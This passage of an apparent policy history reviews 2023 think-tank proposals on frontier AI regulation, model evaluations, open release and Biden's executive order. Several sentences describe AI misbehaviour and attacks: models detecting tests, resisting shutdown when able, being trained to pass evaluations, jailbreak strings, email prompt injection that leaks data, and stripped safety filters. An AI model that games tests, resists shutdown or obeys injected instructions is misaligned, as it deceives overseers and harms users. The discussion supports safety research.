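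In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who had tried out a draft at a workshop, proposed a full system of regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) appeared the same month. In September, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued for limits on releasing the strongest models openly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) focused on the companies that rent out computing power.

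| 2023 | Paper | Authors | Central proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | 21, of whom 13 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic; others at GovAI, CLTR and universities | Test models for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies, and let the results govern training and release |
| May | Schuett and colleagues | 7, all at GovAI | Build standards on 50 safety practices that experts support |
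| July | Anderljung and colleagues | 24, of whom 8 had a post at an AI company; others at GovAI, CNAS, CLTR, universities and a law firm | Safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences |
| July | *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | 11, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities | Four kinds of international body: for expert consensus, standards, shared access and safety research |
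| September | Seger and colleagues | 22, of whom 12 were affiliated with GovAI and none with an AI developer | Keep some very capable models closed, at least at first |
| October | Egan and Heim | 2, at the Harvard Kennedy School and GovAI | Make compute providers check their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk ones |

Seven of the 21 people who wrote the model evaluation paper also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, which cites GovAI's survey several times to show that experts support its proposals. But at least seven of its 24 authors had answered the survey, and two others, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, had helped write the survey. Treating the two documents as separate support for the same rules would therefore count some people twice.

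The author lists overstate agreement in another way. Anderljung et al. and Seger et al. both warn that an author need not endorse every claim. This probably helped them finish quickly, since Anderljung and his 23 co-authors would have needed far longer to agree on every sentence. It also means that nobody can cite their paper as proof that, for example, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz wanted licences.

### A system of rules for frontier AI

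Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping an amateur make a new biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and deceiving people to escape human control. They chose the word "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They did not think any model then in use had reached this level, but they wanted regulators to assume the next generation might.

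Most proposed AI laws dealt with particular uses, such as policing or hiring. The paper gives three reasons why this would not be enough.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute and data, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared abruptly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. People also find new abilities after release. Asking a language model to reason step by step, or connecting it to a calculator or a search engine, can make it much better at solving problems. A regulator who tested only the original model would miss these gains.

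The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards often fail. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email to make the recipient's AI assistant send back private data. Companies can rarely remove the underlying ability, since a model that can write a newsletter can also write propaganda.

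The "proliferation problem" is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, the learned numbers needed to run it. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

Each problem makes the others worse. A company that doesn't know that its model can help design a pathogen won't build a safeguard against that use, and it can't later add one to copies that other people already have.

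Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to create a regulatory regime with three parts. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would develop and keep revising safety standards. Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protections would give regulators information about what companies were doing. Measures to make companies comply would range from voluntary certification to an authority with the power to impose fines to licensing.

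"Frontier AI Regulation" discussed requiring a licence to release a model. This would work roughly as drug approval does, with the developer showing in advance that it had met the standards. The paper also considered a licence to develop a model, because thieves can steal one before its release, and compared this with American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that keep dangerous germs. It supported licences only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate, and it said that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive.

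The proposed standards would require developers to assess a model's dangerous abilities and how reliably people can control it, and to let outside experts examine the model. The assessed risk would determine how developers could release it. After release, they would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months.

| Assessed risk | Example in the paper | What the developer should do |
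| --- | --- | --- |
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer simple biology questions | Release it without extra limits |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keep the weights from risky recipients and watch for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict germs that evade them | Release it with safeguards, such as customer checks |
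| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably remove | An assistant that can design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture | Keep it secure, do not release it and consider deleting it |

*Frontier AI Regulation* was much closer to something an official could use than anything GovAI had published on the subject before 2023. Its definition of frontier AI was the least finished part. A company has to know before training begins whether the rules apply, but nobody could forecast dangerous abilities that early. The paper discussed a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was probably more than any developer had yet used to train a model. Regulators can check such a number in advance, and only rich companies can reach it. But if algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can get the same abilities from half as many operations, and its model falls below the limit. The paper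 suggested lowering the limit over time but made no firm recommendation, and some of its authors preferred to define frontier AI as whatever goes beyond existing models.

### What the tests were for

The standards depend on being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues divided this into two questions. Dangerous-capability tests address what harm a model can do, and alignment tests address whether it tends to do harm. The researchers were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

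"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous abilities to look for, including cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods and recognising when the model is being tested. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming a malicious user misused it or the model itself had harmful aims. Releasing such a model would require very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

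Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller versions of the model and try to forecast what the full model would do. It would test again at intervals during training, and if the results were worrying, it could change its methods, train a weaker model or stop. Outside researchers and auditors would also test the model before release. The developer would then release it gradually and watch what users did with it. It would report its findings to regulators or other developers, and use them to decide how strictly to guard the weights against theft.

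Some of this work was already under way. The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word. The paper's contribution was to connect such tests to decisions.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in testing models for danger. Alignment is much harder to test than ability, because a model that says it has no objection to being switched off may behave differently when it has a real chance to prevent it. A model could also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Developers might train a model to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, and the tests would then stop measuring danger. The paper offers partial remedies, such as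 keeping some tests secret and studying a model's internal workings, but none for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

### Fifty-one experts and fifty statements

Schuett and colleagues collected 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, drawing on the companies' existing practices and announced plans, the research literature and conversations with experts. To decide whom to survey, they chose relevant sectors, then organisations within those sectors, then people within those organisations, and added some individuals. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 responded (55.4%).

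The respondents agreed with nearly everything. On average, 85.2% somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement and only 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several practices:

- assessing risks before release
- testing for dangerous abilities
- commissioning outside audits
- restricting how people can use powerful models
- hiring outside "red teams", who deliberately try to make a model misbehave

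Of the 50 practices, only notifying other AI companies before a release failed to win a majority, with about 42% in favour.

These numbers depend heavily on whom GovAI asked. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at the AI companies in question. Of the 33 who let GovAI publish their names, 11 were at Google DeepMind. The list also includes Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, Robert Trager, who worked there, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. The paper acknowledges that the selection probably favoured experts the team knew, and suggests that later surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

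The 41 people who did not reply are a smaller problem than the people GovAI never invited, such as researchers who thought that talk of AGI was a distraction. If all 41 had opposed risk assessments before release, about 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54%, would still have been in favour. No such calculation can correct for leaving people out of the sample. The survey is therefore good evidence of agreement within the field of AGI safety, but poor evidence that AI experts in general agreed.

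The wording also made the statements easy to agree with. A statement that companies should commission outside audits leaves open who chooses the auditor and what happens if the model fails. Schuett and colleagues recognised that more specific statements would probably have had less support, but wanted to find general practices that others could work out in detail.

On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff rated the list as a whole higher than academics did, at 1.54 against 1.16. But they gave an average of 0.5 to notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, compared with 1.5 among academics. The sample was small and the gap on notifying governments was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if companies prefer precautions that they control themselves.

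### The case against releasing every model openly

When a company releases a model openly, anyone can download its weights and run it. Programmers have shared ordinary software this way for decades, with great benefits. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had been good for most AI too, but expected the risks to outweigh the benefits for some models in the near future.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" gave several reasons why openly releasing a model differs from releasing ordinary software. A model's safeguards are easy to remove. Anyone could turn off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. People can also restore abilities that the developer removed by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Researchers had used open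 models to find strings of characters that make a chatbot obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

Cost would not keep many people out. Meta reported that its largest Llama 2 model took about 1.72 million hours of chip time to train. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 an hour, the paper estimated the cost at $1.7 million to $3.4 million. Anyone could run the finished model on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

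The paper tentatively concludes that openness helps attackers more than defenders. Programmers can usually fix a hole in ordinary software completely and send the fix to every user automatically. Flaws in a large model are harder to understand, and the available fixes are often partial. Users of an open model can also refuse an update, and those who want the dangerous ability have good reason to refuse. The developer can't recall the model either. The conclusion is tentative because the balance will differ from one model to another and defences may improve.

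The paper also suggested other ways to achieve the goals of openness. Companies could release a model in stages, let vetted researchers download it, or offer special access through an API, which lets outsiders use a model while the company keeps the weights. They could also pay members of the public to report faults, although OpenAI's trial of this with ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 entries and apparently few new discoveries. To spread control over AI, the paper favoured public deliberation and democratic regulation, since open release gives most citizens no say in how companies use AI. It also called for governments to enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licences where the stakes were high enough.

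### How much was ready before 2023

Before 2023, the institutes had developed many of the ideas in these papers but had not combined them into proposals. GovAI's policy team had chosen its subjects in 2022 and had already linked compute to danger in its advice to the British compute review that year. Toby Shevlane had also written about controlled access to models in 2022. Seger and colleagues took the argument about attackers and defenders from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe and applied it to the language models of 2023. In 2020, Miles Brundage and others had proposed ways for developers to share reports of AI incidents. Before GPT-3's public release, CSET had tested how useful the model was for disinformation.

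The survey data, the list of nine dangerous abilities, and the full sequence from tests to decisions about training and release were new. The combination of standards, reporting and licences in one regime for frontier models was also new. Customer checks for companies that rent out computing power were already on the American government's agenda, but Egan and Heim adapted them to AI with a compute limit that would change as the technology changed.

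This shows fairly good readiness. Someone starting from nothing in December 2022 could not have drawn on so much earlier thinking or known which 24 people to contact. But an official who asked GovAI in January 2023 for a plan to regulate the most powerful models would not have got one.

### Licences, company interests and closed models

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the field. Google can pay lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can, and a regulator that knows only a few large companies may come to regard their habits as the standard for safety. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing could centralise power. They wanted to limit licensing to the most dangerous models, subsidise compliance for smaller developers and give governments the power to stop abuses of market dominance. They also argued that if the developer of a large model dealt with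 its dangers, small companies could build products on it with more confidence.

Their reply works best for start-ups that use other companies' models, because those start-ups would need no licence. It is weaker for a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI. At the proposed limit, the cost of compute would keep most competitors out anyway, so a licence might add little to the barrier. But if lawmakers later lowered the limit, it would affect many more developers. The subsidies and competition powers would also depend on governments passing further laws. They also recognised that officials might abuse control over licences for political ends.

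This objection is more serious because Leung, Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI while they helped to design rules that could have kept out its rivals. The paper lists the risk that industry expertise will bias regulation towards industry. To reduce this risk, it suggests consulting a wide range of interest groups, using independent experts and making regulators wait before taking jobs at companies they have overseen. It also calls for detailed input from academics and civil society before governments implement any of its proposals.

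These are sensible rules for a future regulator, but they don't remove the interests of the people who wrote the paper. The authors could fairly reply that they proposed fines, outside audits and even deleting a finished model, none of which a company would welcome. A large company might still accept all of these if they burdened its competitors more. The paper on open models also favoured limits and possible licences, and none of its authors worked for an AI developer. It is only a partial check on the influence of those interests, because Anderljung, Schuett and the economist Anton Korinek worked on both papers.

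Supporters of open models objected that closing them would harm safety research and leave a few companies in charge. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who did not want "a centralized, unelected entity" to control such a powerful technology. They answered the objection about research by arguing that different work needs different access. An API is often enough to measure a model's answers, and it can also allow the fine-tuning needed to study how to change the model's behaviour. Only research on a model's internal workings needs nearly full access, and in 2023 the methods for it were not yet good enough for the largest models. Many outside researchers also lacked the computers to run such models.

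The paper reports that the APIs of the time often revealed too little for research. In one case, researchers could not make the comparison they wanted because they could not tell whether two of OpenAI's models differed only in their final training. A company that grants access can also steer research by deciding what to allow. The paper therefore suggests that an independent body, perhaps the British Frontier AI Taskforce, could decide who gets access.

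That would answer much of the objection if such a body existed and companies had to obey it. Without one, outsiders lose access as soon as a company closes a model, and must then rely on its goodwill. The point about internal workings has also become less convincing. By 2024 Anthropic was applying such methods to one of its commercial models, which outsiders could not study in the same way without the weights.

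### What had become of the proposals by 2026

Of the papers' proposals, tests for dangerous abilities fared best. The largest American developers now run them before major releases and publish at least some of the results. Outside organisations, including the British government's institute, also test some models. Several companies have written rules that link test results to safeguards. Anthropic published its version in September 2023, so Seger and colleagues could cite it. Think tank advice does not fully explain why companies adopted the tests, since their staff had helped write the evaluation paper and were already working on tests.

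Some of the duties are now law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists risk assessments and security measures among the requirements governments could place on frontier developers, and cites the European Union's AI Act alongside the 2023 paper. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues discussed.

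Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Open release also remains legal in both, and developers still publish the weights of very capable models.

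## What Washington drew on in 2023

Congress listened to advice on AI throughout 2023 but passed no general AI law. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave dozens of agencies work to do on AI. Its rules for the largest models closely resemble proposals that Jason Matheny had put to Congress that spring. Matheny, who founded CSET, was running RAND by then, so the best American case of uptake came from a think tank established in the 1940s.

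### Who spoke to Congress

Besides ordinary committee hearings, the Senate held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that autumn under Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. The Senate AI Working Group, which he ran with three colleagues, lists their subjects, from elections and copyright to national security. Staff or leaders of CSET, GovAI, CNAS and RAND spoke on at least these occasions:

| Date in 2023 | Setting | Speaker |
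| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 March | Senate Homeland Security Committee | Jason Matheny, RAND |
| 19 April | Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity | Matheny, RAND |
| 22 June | House Science Committee | Matheny, RAND; Dewey Murdick, CSET |
| 19 September | Senate subcommittee on emerging threats | Jeff Alstott, RAND; Murdick, CSET |
| 19 October | Congressional hearing | Paul Scharre, CNAS |
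| 1 November | Insight Forum | Anton Korinek, GovAI |
| 6 December | Insight Forum on national security | Michèle Flournoy, CNAS |

William Hannas of CSET and its non-resident fellow Jeffrey Ding also testified that autumn, about China.

The two forum appearances are weak evidence that senators wanted to hear from the institutes. The Centre for the Governance of AI counts Korinek's talk on AI and jobs as its own, but he is also a professor at the University of Virginia. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists Flournoy first as co-founder of the consulting firm WestExec Advisors and then as chair of CNAS. For the forum on "doomsday scenarios", Axios (2023) named guests from a trade union federation, a venture capital firm and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that had been warning about uncontrollable AI for about two decades.

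An invitation to a hearing is a request for advice, the second level of uptake. But committee staff often invite people who will support what a senator already thinks, and the audience can be small. Republicans boycotted the U.S. Senate hearing on 8 March, Matheny's first of the year, because the chairman refused to let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video.

### What the witnesses recommended

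Matheny's advice became more specific as the spring went on. In March he gave the senators eight suggestions, including to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He also urged caution about releasing large language models openly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had asked about children's safety online, replied that open release was a way to increase transparency, so he does not seem to have taken in the warning.

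Six weeks later, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed numerical thresholds for the idea. He wanted the Pentagon to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and finished models. He suggested 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations" for a training run and 100 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) for a finished model. Pentagon contracts would also require cloud companies to check their customers before any of them trained a large model.

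In testimony to the House Science Committee in June, he put the limit at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added risk assessments before training and red-team tests before release. He said a serious AI accident could set the industry back much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

Murdick was much more cautious at the same hearing. *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (Murdick, 2023) devoted a lot of space to schools, community colleges and immigration, because the importance of people had been CSET's most consistent finding since 2019. On safety, he wanted both voluntary and compulsory reports of harm from AI, as Arnold and Toner had in 2021, together with outside audits and red-teaming. He thought a new oversight body might be useful but wanted Congress to settle some questions first, such as which agencies already had suitable powers, who would pay, and how to stop large companies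 from capturing the regulator. He also asked whether anyone knew if export controls, for which CSET had done much of the research, had slowed America's rivals.

In September Alstott, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office, brought six recommendations:

- owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check anyone who runs a very large computation on them
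- developers of frontier models should protect them from theft
- independent assessors should examine these models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back unsafe ones
- companies should have a legal safe harbour in which to share safety problems with each other and the government
- firms that sell made-to-order genes, or machines that make them, should check their customers
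- someone should screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length for signs of a pathogen

The transcript of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) shows some differences between RAND and CSET. RAND's Alstott said that existing AI could already help people plan biological attacks. CSET's Murdick replied that information about pathogens was already very easy to get, so other measures probably deserved higher priority. When Senator Maggie Hassan proposed hardware that would run only safe AI, an idea close to one of Matheny's long-term research projects, Murdick told her that nobody had a clear way to build it.

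Scharre wanted licences for advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). CNAS (2023) lists his October testimony under the title "Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change", which suggests a broader subject than licensing. In a Foreign Policy article that summer, excerpted by CNAS, he contrasted the new large models with earlier AI, which had spread fast because anyone could download it. If only a few companies can build the strongest systems, a government can identify which companies to license.

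### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a two-page outline for an AI law in September. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted export controls, labels, protections for children and a right for people to sue over harm from AI.

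| Subject | Think tank witnesses | Blumenthal and Hawley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences | Scharre in favour; Murdick wanted other questions answered first | Yes, from a new independent body |
| Tests before release | Matheny and Alstott | A condition of the licence |
| Reports of harm | Murdick | A condition of the licence |
| Legal liability | Murdick wanted to rethink it for all software | Companies liable; no protection under the law that shields websites from suits over users' posts |
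| Reports on computing clusters | Matheny and Alstott | None |
| Gene synthesis | Alstott | None |

The overlap is only general. The two senators had introduced a liability bill eight days before Murdick testified in June, so they did not get that idea from him. The outline also leaves out the two most specific proposals, on clusters and genes.

There was at least some contact over licences. Politico's October article quotes an email of 19 April in which Alstott said he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND's spokesman said this was because it was not yet final. Blumenthal's office also had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI and was paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped to start and that places technology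 specialists in government. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing, but said that the senator made his own decisions.

A much more visible source was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked for licences in May at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a rival company, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The think tanks can claim that Congress asked for their advice and that some of it favoured the same approach as the outline. There is no good evidence that Blumenthal and Hawley adopted RAND's text, and nobody can compare the two without the April proposal itself.

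The outline never became law, and lack of advice was not the main reason. After hearing three experts in September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He admitted that he understood about half of their recommendations and said that senators drafting a bill to match them was "just not going to happen". He wanted to put someone in charge who could hire specialists. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer was still promising bipartisan legislation when the last forum ended in December.

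### RAND and the drafting of the executive order

A president's staff write executive orders in private, so outsiders know about RAND's part mainly from Politico and a later letter by a hostile senator. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the order.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz repeated Politico's report that a senior information scientist at RAND, which was Alstott's title, and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked mainly on Section 4, which covers safety and security. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

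According to Cruz, a RAND spokesman described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also reports that the spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND exists to do research and share it. RAND later said that Matheny himself had no role in drafting the order.

These accounts differ on how much RAND wrote, but they agree that it contributed. They are solid evidence that RAND gave advice. Officials may also have copied RAND's wording, since an "initial recommendation" can be a paragraph that an official pastes into a draft. Only the drafts could show whether this happened, and neither RAND nor the White House has published them.

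Cruz went further and claimed, wrongly, that the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order gave no agency the power to hold back an unsafe model, and it did not require independent assessors or create the safe harbour. Companies had to report how they protected their models, but the order set no minimum standard of protection. Cruz's claim is closer to the truth on computing clusters and gene synthesis.

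CSET's clearest link to the order is Ben Buchanan, who was on loan from Georgetown to the White House. This is the third level of uptake, and it meant that someone from CSET was working at the White House while officials wrote the order. GovAI had less contact. It answered two public requests for comments, on national priorities for AI and on how to hold AI companies accountable, and Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung met officials in Washington. Anyone could answer those requests, so GovAI's answers are better evidence that it was willing to advise than that officials sought its advice.

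### Reports on large training runs

Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, very powerful models. The companies had to describe their security, say who held the model's weights, and hand over their red-team results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

| Source | Training run | Computing cluster |
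| --- | --- | --- |
| Matheny, April | More than 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations | More than 1,000 AI chips |
| Matheny, June | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | "Very large" |
| Alstott, September | No number | More than 10,000 advanced chips |
| The order, October | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | At least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second |

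Matheny's April and June limits for training runs are in different units, which may explain why the limit appears to fall by a factor of ten. If he multiplied operations by the length of the numbers in bits, as the 2022 chip rule did, a run with 16-bit numbers would reach his April limit at 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ 16, or about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is close to his June figure and to the figure in the order.

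The cluster limits are much further apart. Reaching 10<sup>20</sup> would take about 160,000 of Nvidia's A100s, or about 50,000 of the newer H100s, at their 8-bit speed. The order therefore left out many clusters that Matheny or Alstott would have covered. A cluster exactly at the order's limit could complete a reportable training run in less than 12 days if it ran at full speed throughout.

The choice of 10<sup>26</sup> is weak evidence by itself of whose work Washington drew on. It is a round number a little above the largest training runs of the time, so anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation would put a limit there. Anderljung and his colleagues discussed the same number in July. Matheny had used it in public by then, but their draft was already circulating, so it is not clear who came up with it first.

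The combination is stronger evidence, because in April Matheny had named the same law, wanted reports on both training runs and clusters, and proposed a limit of about the same size. Government lawyers could have found the Defense Production Act without him, since both Trump and Biden had used it during the pandemic. But the match, together with the reports that RAND supplied drafts for this section, makes it likely that the White House adopted a design from RAND. This is the strongest case in either country of the highest level of uptake.

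Matheny had left the White House only in the summer of 2022, and Alstott had worked there too, so one good alternative explanation is that they took the idea with them from government. In that case, the officials who wrote the order were partly getting their own thinking back.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

Someone who can't buy enough chips can rent them through the cloud. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities.

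Matheny had wanted checks on every customer, foreign or American, and wanted to impose them through federal contracts. Alstott also wanted to cover everyone.

The main source was instead the January 2021 order that GovAI's annual report links to. Trump signed it in his last days in office to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and Biden's order explicitly builds on it. Both orders rest on emergency powers against foreign threats, which explains why Americans were exempt. The reports on AI training were new, and the think tanks had asked for something like them. RAND probably advised on this provision, since it is in Section 4, but the basic design was already government policy.

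### Screening orders for synthetic genes

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. Biden told the White House science office to write a framework for such screening. Agencies that fund life sciences research would then require recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

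Alstott's testimony, given less than six weeks before the order, is the think tank text closest to it. He asked for the same two checks, on the buyer and on the sequence, but wanted them to be compulsory for everyone, while the order affected only federally funded researchers.

The idea of screening was also much older than the debate about chatbots. The larger companies had agreed on common practices in 2009, and the health department had published voluntary guidance in 2010. Biosecurity specialists spent the following decade asking the government to make screening compulsory. Even Murdick, who doubted that chatbots made biological attacks much easier, mentioned screening as one of the better measures. Because support was so wide, the provision is evidence only that officials took advice from RAND among others.

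Alstott's warning about AI may have made the old proposal more urgent, but his evidence for the warning was thin. He told the senators that RAND was still comparing how well teams with and without AI help could plan a biological attack. RAND published the results in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the plans. That finding applies to the models of 2023, and later ones are far more capable. Hassan had a more vivid example from the first Insight Forum, where a speaker said his team had got Meta's model to give instructions for a biological weapon after a few hours' work and $800.

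### Testing by NIST

Biden asked NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models, including by red teams, and to add a guide on generative AI to its risk framework. He also asked it to help make testbeds available.

In a 2021 CSET brief, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner proposed a National AI Testbed at NIST. In June 2023, Matheny asked the House Science Committee to make sure that NIST had enough money for its AI work. But NIST was the obvious choice even without the brief or his request, since Congress had already ordered it to write the risk framework. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in May the White House had also announced a public assessment of leading companies' models. No public evidence shows that officials took the testbed idea from CSET's brief, so this case does not clearly reach even the first level.

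GovAI joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up to help with this work, in January 2024. The consortium had about 200 members, according to GZERO Media's *Biden preaches AI safety*, so membership did little to distinguish GovAI. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST in December 2023, worried about how research from groups like RAND might influence the agency.

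### What came from elsewhere

Most of the order has little to do with frontier models. Sections cover civil rights, workers, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and their main forerunner is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write it, testified beside Matheny in March. He wanted developers to test any system that affects people's rights or access to services, prevent it from discriminating, and keep a human available for when it fails. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gave the committee examples of such failures, including software in Michigan that wrongly labelled up to 40,000 claims for unemployment benefit as fraudulent. Some claimants went bankrupt.

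Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, was in charge of the president's AI strategy and had no background in the institutes. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* describes him in the spring of 2023 wondering whether people were worried enough about AI. He invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House. Harris's group, the Center for Humane Technology, was known for criticising social media.

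Washington also drew on voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made to the White House on 21 July. The companies promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, protect the model weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Three months later, Biden turned the testing promise into a legal duty to report test results.

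The commitments still had some connection to the think tanks. Company employees had helped to write the May paper on model evaluation, and the companies promised to test for some of the dangers it covered. Ideas that GovAI's staff had helped to develop could therefore have reached the White House through the companies, even if no official had read the paper.

Government lawyers also strongly influenced the order, because a president can use only the powers that existing laws give him. He could demand information under the Defense Production Act, attach conditions to research grants and give instructions to NIST, but he could not set up a licensing regime or make every gene company screen its orders. A proposal that fitted one of his existing powers had a much better chance of being adopted than one that needed a new law. Matheny had worked in the White House and knew this, which is probably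 one reason his proposal did better than GovAI's discussion of licences.

In *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*, the consultants Triolo and Perera (2023) described the order as consolidating many of the administration's previous efforts. They also wrote in the title that it "Offers Few Concrete Measures".

### After the revocation

The executive order needed no vote in Congress, which also made it easy to cancel. In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that it "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. Congress did not act, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

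The reporting duty, the provision most likely to have been RAND's design, had the least lasting effect on federal policy. The Commerce Department collected some reports and proposed a rule in September 2024 to make them quarterly, but did not finalize it. The compute threshold outlasted the duty because California's 2025 law uses it.

The rule on cloud customers was also still a proposal when Trump returned to office. His 2021 executive order remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still require identity checks on foreign customers, but it was no longer instructed to ask about AI training.

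Gene synthesis screening had more bipartisan support. The science office published its framework in 2024, and in May 2025 Trump told it to revise or replace the framework. His AI plan that July again proposed that institutions with federal research money use only suppliers that screen orders.

NIST kept most of its new work. Its guide to generative AI remained available, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up at NIST just after the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center still tests models by agreement with the companies that make them.

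## How the ethics institutes met the argument about extinction

Much of Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. The ethics institutes had studied these subjects for years, and some of them were at least as ready for 2023 as GovAI was. When company heads and ministers began talking about human extinction that spring, many researchers at these institutes objected that governments would neglect the harm AI was already doing.

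### Four institutes and their donors

The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute opened before CSET. AI Now's donors included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022*, Ada's director, Carly Kind (2022), thanked the Nuffield Foundation, the EU AI Fund, the Health Foundation, the Generation Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council.

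The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is younger and smaller. Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out as co-leader of its ethical AI team. The Ford and MacArthur foundations each gave it $1 million that year.

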